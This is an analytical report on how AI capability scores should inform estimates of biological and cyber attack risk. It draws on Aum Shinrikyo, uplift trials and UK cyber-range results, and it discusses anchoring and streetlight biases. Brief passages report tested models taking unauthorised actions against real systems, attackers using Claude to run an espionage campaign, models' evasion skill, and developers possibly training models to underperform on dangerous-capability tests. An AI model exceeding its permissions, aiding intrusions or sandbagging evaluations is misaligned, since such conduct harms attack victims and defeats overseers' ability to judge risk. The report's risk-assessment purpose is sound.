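The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and staff than a lone attacker would, but its biological weapons still failed. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, obtained accounts from key members of the cult for their study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on the first edition of that study, which Bleek worked on in its early stages.

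In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin. It produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near targets that included two American naval bases and Japan's parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned and showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the cult released 10 to 20 tonnes of what it hoped was anthrax, again without harming anyone. Bleek thinks both attempts most likely failed because the cult never had a dangerous strain.

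The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had no practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, said that biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult did make nerve gas. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to waste the time of groups like his.

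Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", because several other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had found a dangerous strain. If the cult had a 10% chance of success at each of four steps (both numbers are invented), its overall chance would have been 1 in 10,000. Help that guaranteed success at any one step would have raised that only to 1 in 1,000.

The case is less clear evidence about one person with AI. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the work. Its members were interested in earthquake machines and plasma guns, and they began mass production without evidence that they had a dangerous organism. A good adviser would have pointed out that they lacked this evidence, and a current AI model might have too. They might not have listened, since Asahara's whims seem to have driven the programme. A lone attacker wouldn't have to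 please a leader like that, but also wouldn't have the cult's money or its two dozen properties in Japan.

The cult's two agents also don't spread from person to person the way an epidemic virus does, so the cult had to produce them in bulk and get them to every victim. Its failures at those stages are weak evidence about an attack with a contagious virus, but its trouble with basic laboratory work is still relevant.

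Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread anthrax, the American letters of 2001. If Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher the FBI suspected, sent them, then one person had enough skill to kill without a team. That would be evidence against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, in which no individual can know enough. But it would also support the weaker version, because Ivins had the practical experience that Aum lacked.

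### How long people keep trying

Aum kept returning to biological weapons over about three years, and few individuals would last that long. Righetti estimates that 32% of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort are still trying at three months, and 8% at twelve. These figures are rough, since past plots suggest that about half last three months, and his range for twelve months is 2% to 30%.

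Giving up early matters because novices need time to learn. The median respondent in the survey that Righetti uses gave people with a science degree a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these answers with his persistence estimates gives the following picture for 1,000 graduates who have put in a month:

| When they stop | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
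|---|---|---|---|
| Before three months | 680 | close to zero | close to zero |
| Three to six months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| Six to twelve months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| After a year or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |

About 10 of the 1,000 succeed, which matches Righetti's overall estimate of 1%. In his own, more detailed calculation, people who keep going for at least a year account for 63% of the successes.

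An AI model that doubled the success rate of people who last a year, and helped no one else, would raise the number of successes from about 10 to 15. One that let people achieve in three months what now takes a year would raise it to at least 22, because all 320 people who last three months would then have a 7% chance of success. Faster learning would therefore add more successes than better results among those who last a year, but even a fourfold gain in speed might only double the total.

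How well an uplift trial predicts attackers' success also depends on how many of them give up. In one of Righetti's scenarios, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months from 1% to 11%. He uses 11% as the success rate for all graduates who try. But if only 32% of them keep trying for three months, and 11% of those succeed, the success rate among everyone who started is 3.5%. The true figure could be higher, since some would continue for longer and a good coach might keep people from giving up. Still, an elevenfold rise in a trial could easily become a three- or fourfold rise among real attackers.

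### Help with several steps

The 1/p limit applies to each step separately, and a general-purpose model might help with many steps. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, perfect help with the last two steps would raise the overall chance from 1% to 50%. Modest help with all three steps, multiplying the chance of success at each by 1.5, would raise it to 3.4%.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, and said that no single step would stop every attempt. His model shows how much more expected deaths rise when two factors change together. It starts from a baseline of about 2,000 expected deaths a year. When he raises only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000. They rise by a smaller factor than the success rate because graduates account for only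 part of the risk. When he raises only the graduates' willingness to attack, to one in a million a year, expected deaths stay below 33,000. Raising both takes them above 100,000.

For this to happen through capability alone, AI would have to help with practical skill as well as information. Righetti describes a future AI coach that watches a novice through a camera, corrects mistakes as they happen and sets exercises that get harder with practice. Such coaching would resemble working beside an expert more than reading a protocol does, which would weaken Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection. It wouldn't necessarily answer the objection, because a coach can't pass on habits that no expert has noticed or recorded.

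There is less evidence on whether AI can help someone join the steps together. Active Site's participants did each task separately. The AI agents in LabBench often failed to choose the next step that the laboratory had chosen. A result that passes one test may not be good enough to use in the next step, so good scores on separate tasks can overstate the chance of finishing the whole project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends watching how scientists cope with AI's instructions in their own work. Advocates of harder tests want a start-to-finish trial, which would measure the overall chance directly. Researchers would then not have to multiply separate results and assume that the steps were independent.

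### Severity

The harm a successful attack would do is separate from its probability. Suppose AI doubles the yearly chance of a successful attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the attack would kill 100 people, expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. If it would kill a million, they rise from 1,000 to 2,000. AI doubles expected deaths in both cases, but only the second increase would justify expensive safeguards.

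Epidemics dominate estimates of biological risk, even though no terrorist has caused one, because a single epidemic could kill so many people. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological attacks between 1970 and 2019. Most of those attacks used agents that can't start an epidemic, and he calculates that such agents would cause over 1,000 deaths a year only if there were more than ten attacks a year, each killing more than 100 people. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year.

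Nobody has data on deliberate epidemics, so Righetti estimates their severity from natural ones. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the expected harm therefore comes from these very rare epidemics. Analysts who disagree about them will get very different risk figures from the same capability test, though they could still agree on how many times larger AI makes the risk.

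That agreement depends on AI leaving severity unchanged, but AI might change it. For example, novices with an AI coach may cause less harm than experts. Righetti gives every group's attacks the same chance of becoming an epidemic, but the experts and superforecasters who reviewed his model thought the chance differed between groups. If novices are less likely to cause an epidemic, his coaching scenario overstates the increase in risk.

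AI could also make attacks worse. In Righetti's virus-discovery scenario, a model that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning also helps them find a more dangerous virus. He raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the average deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, compared with 14,000 from coaching alone. (This is less than the sixfold increase you would get by multiplying the two changes, because the totals come from simulations that draw each input from a wide range.) The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, so most of the extra deaths come from greater severity.

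The six experts who reviewed the model gave medians of 68,000 deaths with virus discovery and 7,000 without it, an even larger difference. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their answers aren't independent of his. Their range for the higher figure was also wide, from 3,000 to 1.1 million.

Capability evidence matters more in this scenario because the 1/p limit, which exists because a person's chance of passing a step can't exceed 100%, doesn't apply to severity. The number of deaths is limited only by the world's population. Virus discovery would also make experts who can already make a known virus more dangerous. They would gain little from a laboratory coach but could do much more harm with a worse virus.

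It is also the hardest of these abilities to test. Nobody can release a virus to see whether it spreads, and laboratory experiments are a poor guide to what would happen among people. Righetti proposes that a team of experts use AI to produce a design in a secure setting, and that a panel judge whether it would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The result would be an opinion, and opinions in this area differ widely. When the survey asked whether a design that could cause an epidemic already exists, the answers fell into two opposed groups. If one does exist, AI would raise the chance of an epidemic by less, though it could still increase the number of deaths.

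## Why capability evidence weighs differently for cyber and biological risk

Six properties affect how much weight a capability score should get in an estimate of cyber or biological risk. One is how closely the test resembles the real act. In a hacking test, a model can take control of a realistic company network, but the best available test of an AI-designed virus may be a panel's opinion. The other properties are how much of the attack happens on a computer, how many people already attempt it, how soon forecasts can be checked against real incidents, whether the harm comes as many small losses or a few very large ones, and how fast defenders can use the same AI.

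### How closely the test resembles the attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

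The commands a model runs in this cyber exercise are much like the ones it would run on a real network. Biology tests are less like the real work, because even a perfect written protocol only describes what someone would have to do in a laboratory.

The Last Ones was still easier to attack than most real targets. The model started inside the network, which had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

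The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while an older one never did. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, and the later results AISI published in May.

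| Exercise | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
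| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten runs per model, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the Zero Energy results, because a model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

Zero Energy had automated security software, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes other ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off an important Windows protection, and a misconfigured router gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But better supporting software or a person guiding the model could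 have improved the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's security, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. These views are consistent because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes.

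The lack of defenders matters because a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never solved Zero Energy. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but only 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. In the formula for expected harm, this would raise s, the chance of technical success, but barely change e, the chance of escaping detection. Irregular thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

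In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI later said its Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. Outside testers can check a cyber rating more directly than a biology rating because they can have the model attack a target, but the cyber rating still isn't a risk estimate.

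*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (CSIS and AISI, 2026) describes incidents in 2026 in which models under test at several organisations, including OpenAI and AISI, took unauthorised actions against real systems. These incidents show that the tested skill can work outside a test, but they aren't evidence about what human attackers want or would manage to do.

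### How much of the attack happens on a computer

A model attacking a network can run a command, see the result and try something else without waiting for anyone. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. An attacker could afford many failures at those prices.

Biological work includes physical steps that a model can't do as fast as it can produce designs. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to write thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The AI produced designs far faster than the researchers could test them, and the study also needed experts, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. An evaluation that covered only the design step would have left out most of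 this work.

A novice attacking a network may be able to hand the whole technical task to a model, so the model's own score can be a better guide to what a novice could achieve in a cyberattack than in laboratory work.

Some parts of a cyberattack aren't technical, though. Someone has to get the model into the network and past its developer's safeguards, and a criminal has to turn the access into money. As an invented example, suppose a ransomware gang breaks into 10 companies a month and has enough people to negotiate with 15. If AI raises break-ins to 100, the gang can still negotiate with only 15, so its number of paying victims might rise by half instead of tenfold. The gang's income could grow in proportion to its break-ins only if AI also helped with the negotiations.

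A spy doesn't have this problem, because access to the information is most of what the spy wants. Someone who releases a contagious virus doesn't have it either, because the virus does harm without further effort once it starts to spread. Success is much harder in biology, but fewer steps separate it from harm.

### How many people already attempt it

In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Of these, 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. These figures cover only one country, and only the attacks that victims chose to report. By contrast, Righetti's assumption about science and engineering graduates implies less than one attempted biological attack a year.

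Many people already attempt cyberattacks, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether anyone would use a better tool. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 5% succeed. If AI doubles the success rate, there will be 50 more successful attacks a year, even if nobody new starts attacking. For biological attacks, the analyst first has to estimate the number of attempts, and those estimates can differ by a factor of hundreds.

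There is also direct evidence that attackers use AI in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them, with people stepping in mainly at important decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first large-scale cyber espionage conducted almost entirely by AI.

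The campaign is good evidence that a capable attacker will hand much of the work to a model. It is weaker evidence that AI lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before, since state hackers could already break into networks. The account also comes from Anthropic, whose model the group used. Anthropic could see what happened on its own service, but outsiders can't easily check how much of the work the model did.

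Ordinary criminals have also adopted AI, but mostly not the most capable models. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers are combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The speed, scale and cost of the attacks have changed, but the weaknesses they exploit are all old, and the NCSC says the tools provide no new capability.

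An analyst who watched only the hardest exercises could have missed this rise. The price and availability of moderately capable models would have been better warning signs. When attacks become cheaper, attackers make more attempts, which can greatly increase the risk even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

### How quickly incidents correct a forecast

Britain has 80 nationally significant incidents a year, or about 20 a quarter. If AI doubled the rate, there would be about 40 in the next quarter. If the rate hadn't changed and incidents were independent, a count of 40 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 quarters. Incidents aren't quite independent, because a single flaw can lead to many break-ins, but a doubling should still become clear within a year.

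Biological forecasts get almost no such correction. In Righetti's model, AI coaching raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance of ten years without one is 98.5% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher rate, so ten years without one would favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Reaching a ratio of 4 would take about 150 years without one.

Cyber forecasts can be proved wrong quickly, so they can also show when scores are a poor guide to harm. Nationally significant incidents fell by about 60%, from the 204 that the NCSC counted in the year to August 2025 to 80 in the following year. Over much the same period, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete grew several times over. A forecast that serious incidents would rise in proportion would have been badly wrong.

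The fall in the count doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. The NCSC may have classified incidents differently, defences may have improved, and most of the year had passed before any model finished The Last Ones. The rise in AI-assisted attacks also began in September, just after the count ended. These explanations imply different results for the next count, so analysts will soon be able to compare them, whereas nobody can do the same for a forecast of epidemics.

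Analysts can also use attack counts to calibrate cyber evaluations. If attacks on a certain kind of network rise each time models pass a certain exercise, analysts can use that exercise to predict the next rise. If attacks don't rise, analysts can give the score less weight. For biological risk, analysts have to calibrate quizzes against laboratory trials, then judge separately how laboratory success relates to attacks.

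### Many small losses or a few vast ones

Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This damage comes from a very large number of attacks, and only about 4% of those reported to the NCSC were nationally significant. An analyst can therefore use past attacks to estimate the typical harm and spend most of her effort on how AI will change the number of attacks that succeed.

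For biological risk, most of the expected harm comes from epidemics that have never happened, so analysts have no typical losses to start from, and their guess about severity can affect the risk estimate more than the evaluation score does.

Cyberattacks can also do exceptional damage. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused severe and prolonged disruption for individuals and the wider economy, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The NCSC expects that criminals will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Records of ordinary fraud and ransomware provide little evidence of how much harm such an attack would do.

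### How fast defenders can use the same tool

Software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, and every flaw they fix leaves attackers one fewer to use. In a pilot of the British government's Project DROMOS, frontier AI found hundreds of potential issues in government code. AISI tried several models on its own systems, and each model found something worth patching. CSIS reports that after the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

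A higher cyber score is therefore evidence about defence as well as attack. If attackers could find twice as many flaws, but owners had already fixed half of them, attackers would have about as many to use as before. This is a reason to give a cyber score less weight in a long-term estimate than the other properties suggest.

The defenders' advantage depends on how much they use it. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced patches for only 11. Organisations then typically take weeks to install patches, though Haigh advises them to do it within hours. He expects open models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027, so defenders with early access to the best models have a limited time to benefit from it.

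Good test results don't guarantee good defence either. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, about using frontier models to protect government systems, warns that tests in artificial settings give only a limited understanding of real use.

Defence against epidemics takes longer than defence against cyberattacks. AI can help people watch for outbreaks and design vaccines, and CSIS recommends investing in both. But after a vaccine is designed, it still has to be tested, manufactured and given to large numbers of people. Even if a model cut the same amount of time from designing a weapon and designing a vaccine, defenders would still have all of that work to do.

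### When a score deserves more weight

A cyber score deserves more weight when the test includes the obstacles a real attacker would face. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, such as phishing or attacks on public-facing applications. A test that starts inside the network skips the break-in. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur writes that AISI plans to test models from outside Zero Energy as well as from inside. Adding a security team that responds to alarms would fill the other large gap.

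An evaluation should also give the model the tools an attacker would. Booz Allen tested 18 models without any supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed an intrusion into a defended network. Adding a cheap piece of software then overturned Booz Allen's ranking of the models, as The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports.

The weight of an evaluation result also depends on whether attackers are held back by lacking the tested skill. Most successful attacks still use known flaws, weak passwords or deception. A gang that targets poorly protected companies gains little from a model that can break into a hardened network, though it may gain a lot from one that attacks more companies at once. An attacker who has spent months failing to get into one well-defended organisation could succeed with the model that can break into hardened networks.

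Even in cyber, a model's high score may not mean that people do better when they use it as an assistant. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial at RAND with 157 people, half of whom had access to AI. Access to AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed any of three full attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

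This result resembles that of the Active Site biology trial, even though the work was entirely digital. The participants used 2025 models, such as o3 and GPT-5, and half of those with AI encountered refusals. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and the researchers think this early help gave them the basic skills or motivation to continue. The trial should lower estimates of how much those models helped amateurs. It is much weaker evidence about Astra, because a model that can complete an attack by itself doesn't need a skilled partner.

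In biology, hands-on trials deserve more weight than quizzes, but a score on a computer-based test can matter a lot if the person using the model already has the practical skills. CSIS thinks AI could strengthen a well-equipped laboratory or a technically capable insider, even if it can't make a novice dangerous. If the insider lacks only a design, the missing step happens on a computer, so a test of AI design ability could be as close to the real task as a hacking exercise is to a real cyberattack.

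Some cyber risks should be treated more like biological ones. Attacks meant to cause long failures of power or water supplies are rare, so there are few incidents to check forecasts against. A model's success on Zero Energy is good reason to expect more break-ins at ordinary companies. Estimating the chance of a months-long blackout also requires evidence about who would want to cause one, whether they could stay undetected and how quickly engineers could restore power.

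## Whether measurable capability draws too much attention

Capability scores may get too much weight in risk estimates simply because they are available. The streetlight effect is the tendency to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters, so it affects which evidence people collect. Anchoring affects how they interpret that evidence, by keeping their estimates too close to a number they have seen, even an irrelevant one. A field could suffer from either without the other.

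### Searching under the streetlight

The streetlight effect is named after a joke about a drunk man who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost it somewhere else. Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* uses the joke to explain how doctors came to give heart-attack patients harmful drugs. The drugs steadied the heartbeat, which was quick to measure, but in the early 1990s cardiologists realised that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year.

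The same thing can happen when everyone behaves rationally. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models groups who choose between projects of unknown value and learn from one another's results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five teams each choose one of five projects in each of two years. Each project has a 50% chance of being worth nothing, a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10, and teams can share a project without reducing its value. If no project's value is known in advance, each team tries a different project in the first year, and they all choose the best of the five in the second. Each team can expect a total of about 11.7.

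Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 5. If the other teams stick with that project, a team can expect 9.5 from trying something else and 10 from sticking with it too. So they all stick with it, and each ends up with 10 instead of 11.7.

In an online experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, telling players about a middling project lowered the group's payoffs by 5% and its chance of finding the best project by 56%. Telling them about the best project helped. The researchers found a similar pattern in genetics, where a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases whose early research had found a promising but second-rate gene than for those whose early leads were poor.

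If capability tests are like the middling project, researchers could do too many of them even though each researcher chooses sensibly. If they are like the best project, it helps that they are available early. Which case applies depends on how much each kind of evidence would narrow the risk estimate. Suppose an analyst knows the chance of technical success to within 10%, but knows the number of willing attackers and the severity of an attack only to within a factor of 10 each. If the errors are independent, her risk estimate is good to within a factor of about 26. Knowing the chance of technical success exactly would leave that factor at about 26, while narrowing the number of attackers to within a factor of 3 would cut it to about 13.

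These numbers make the tests look more informative than they are, because a precise score doesn't give a precise chance of technical success. If that chance is also uncertain by a factor of 10, a good laboratory trial could narrow the risk estimate as much as good data on attackers would. Quizzes, which are easier to measure, may then draw attention away from both laboratory trials and attackers.

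### Signs of it in AI risk research

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers assess the properties of their systems mostly through capability tests. They add that when a developer chooses and pays an outside assessor, this commercial arrangement can favour fast, quantitative methods over slower studies of how people and institutions use the technology.

The clearest example is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which left out models' ability to do biological research on their own and to work with specialised biology tools because no standard benchmarks existed. Yet it called these abilities critical areas for future assessment and said they could give attackers a qualitatively different level of help. The omission is evidence that people test what has a benchmark, but it isn't evidence that they neglect intent, because the omitted abilities are themselves capabilities.

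Researchers do sometimes move on to questions that are harder to measure. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks, and knew of none that connected access to information with the later steps of an attack. Within a year, Active Site was running its laboratory trial.

Counting published work would be a more systematic check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, so benchmarks provide little information about severity. But a review of benchmarks can't show how much other research deals with attackers. Measuring that would require a count of all the work on AI misuse, sorted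 by the factor in the risk estimate that each study informs.

Funding data would help too. Open Philanthropy's call for better capability tests offered grants of roughly $0.2 million to $5 million, but that doesn't show an imbalance without a comparable figure for research on attackers. A count of public grants would also miss governments' secret research on terrorists.

Some assessments already consider more than capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* grades the risk of biological AI by combining capability with accessibility and the possible consequences. It rates the design of genetic circuits as only a moderate risk, because a design needs much more work before it is dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, mentions a RAND tool that scores an actor's capacity as well as the ways someone might modify a virus. Neither scheme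 grades whether anyone wants to attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* criticizes developers for often leaving their assumptions about attackers implicit, but its own profiles leave out motive. Righetti's model does account for motive. The criticism that there is a streetlight effect therefore looks most plausible for willingness to attack, though nobody seems to have measured how much it is neglected.

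### The case for measuring the easy thing first

Starting with what is easy to measure makes sense if the measurement is cheap and the thing measured changes quickly. *BioTIER* argues that uplift studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. A capability score from two years ago describes models that few people still use, whereas a survey of extremists' intentions from the same time may still be roughly right.

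Cheap tests can also show when an expensive test is worth running. Open Philanthropy asked for research on whether simple evaluations can predict the results of costly ones or flag surprises that deserve a closer look. On this view, it is reasonable to start with capabilities that are easy to measure, provided someone eventually examines those that are harder to measure.

The heart drugs show why that condition matters. Heartbeat regularity was easy to measure and changed quickly, so it met both tests, but it was a mistake to use it as a substitute for survival.

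A little data on how people use a model can sometimes make a simple test more informative. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. In their example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Hate or toxicity requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Per 100,000 requests of all kinds, this gives about 1 harmful answer about self-harm and about 7 involving hate or toxicity, a much bigger difference than the refusal rates alone suggest. Doing this for biological attacks would be harder, because an ordinary sample of conversations may not contain a single serious attacker.

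### When the score becomes a target

The defence of cheap tests also assumes that scores stay informative once decisions depend on them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with language model evaluations, applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers usually want high scores on ability tests, but a low score on a dangerous capability test can spare them the cost of extra safeguards.

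A developer could lower a model's score by removing the dangerous ability, which would reduce the risk. It could also train the model to do badly on questions that look like the test, without reducing the risk. Open Philanthropy asked, as an open research question, how easily someone could do this without detection. It didn't accuse any developer of having done it.

Even a few cases of dangerous models being tuned to score low would make low scores less reassuring. A low score on an easy test is good evidence of safety only because dangerous models seldom get one. If tuning let them score low as often as harmless models do, a low score would be no evidence of safety. Outside testers can guard against this by keeping some questions private and changing the format, since a model trained to fail one version may still pass another.

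### Anchoring on a score

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. The chapter *Anchoring effect* calls such effects among the most robust and easily replicated findings in psychology.

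The wheel numbers were 55 points apart and the medians 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over into the answers. An expert who sees a 55% score on a virology test is more likely to let it affect her estimate of an intermediate step than her estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic, which is usually put at around 1% or less. Suppose she is estimating the chance that a novice with the model would succeed in the laboratory, and that fully allowing for practical skill would bring her to 5%. If she starts from 55% and 36% of the gap remains, she stops at 23%. Her overall risk estimate multiplies this chance by other factors, so it is also more than four times too high.

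Anchoring could also distort estimates of whether a whole attack would succeed. *Judgment under Uncertainty* cites an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of winning was 48%, but most people preferred this bet to one with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the high chance of each draw and adjusting too little for the number of draws. An attacker also has to complete every step, so an expert who starts from a model's success at one step may overestimate the chance of completing the attack.

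Precise scores may also create false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more exact than they are. An estimate accurate only to within a factor of 26 may seem reliable if one of its inputs is a score of 56.4%. Several similar test results could increase that confidence, because people tend to trust evidence that agrees even when each piece mostly repeats the others.

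### Anchoring on a history without attacks

Someone who starts from history can make the opposite mistake. No AI-assisted attack has killed people on the scale of an epidemic, so the obvious starting point for an estimate is close to zero. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can remember or imagine it. They warned that people may badly underestimate a risk if its dangers are hard to picture.

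The historical record is relevant and a reasonable place to start, but it would be a mistake to adjust too little for what has changed. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant rate above about one every 17 years. But almost all of that reassurance comes from the years before April 2025, when models first matched top teams of virologists on a written test. Two years without an epidemic would rule out only a rate above 1.5 a year, which is higher than anyone proposes.

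Suppose AI has raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 1%. An analyst who starts at 0.1% and leaves 36% of the gap uncorrected estimates about 0.7%, a third too low. If she thinks in multiples, so that the same 36% shortfall applies on a logarithmic scale, she estimates about 0.4%, less than half the right figure.

Where bioterrorism has no precedent, Righetti tries to avoid depending on a single record by using comparable events from other fields. This gives an analyst several starting points, though she still has to judge which ones resemble the case in question.

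Studies of past attackers can have a streetlight effect too. Researchers know a great deal about Aum Shinrikyo partly because former members talked to them, but they can't study people who gave up alone and told nobody.

### How to test for anchoring

Capability scores may plausibly anchor experts' estimates of AI risk, though no published experiment seems to have tested this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to imagine scores, and SaferAI's pilot had experts work from benchmark results, but a score carries real information, so changing an estimate after seeing one isn't necessarily a mistake.

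A test would have to distinguish between learning from a score and anchoring on it. Researchers could ask specialists for the yearly probability of a defined attack, how often dangerous and harmless models would get various scores, and how much a dangerous model would multiply the risk. They would then show each specialist a randomly chosen score for a hypothetical model and ask for the probability again. Bayes' rule gives the change that each specialist's own answers justify. In the example at the start of the report, a pass should raise the estimate from 1.1 to 1.31 in 1,000. If specialists with those beliefs typically raised it to 2 in 1,000, they would be giving the score more weight than their own answers support.

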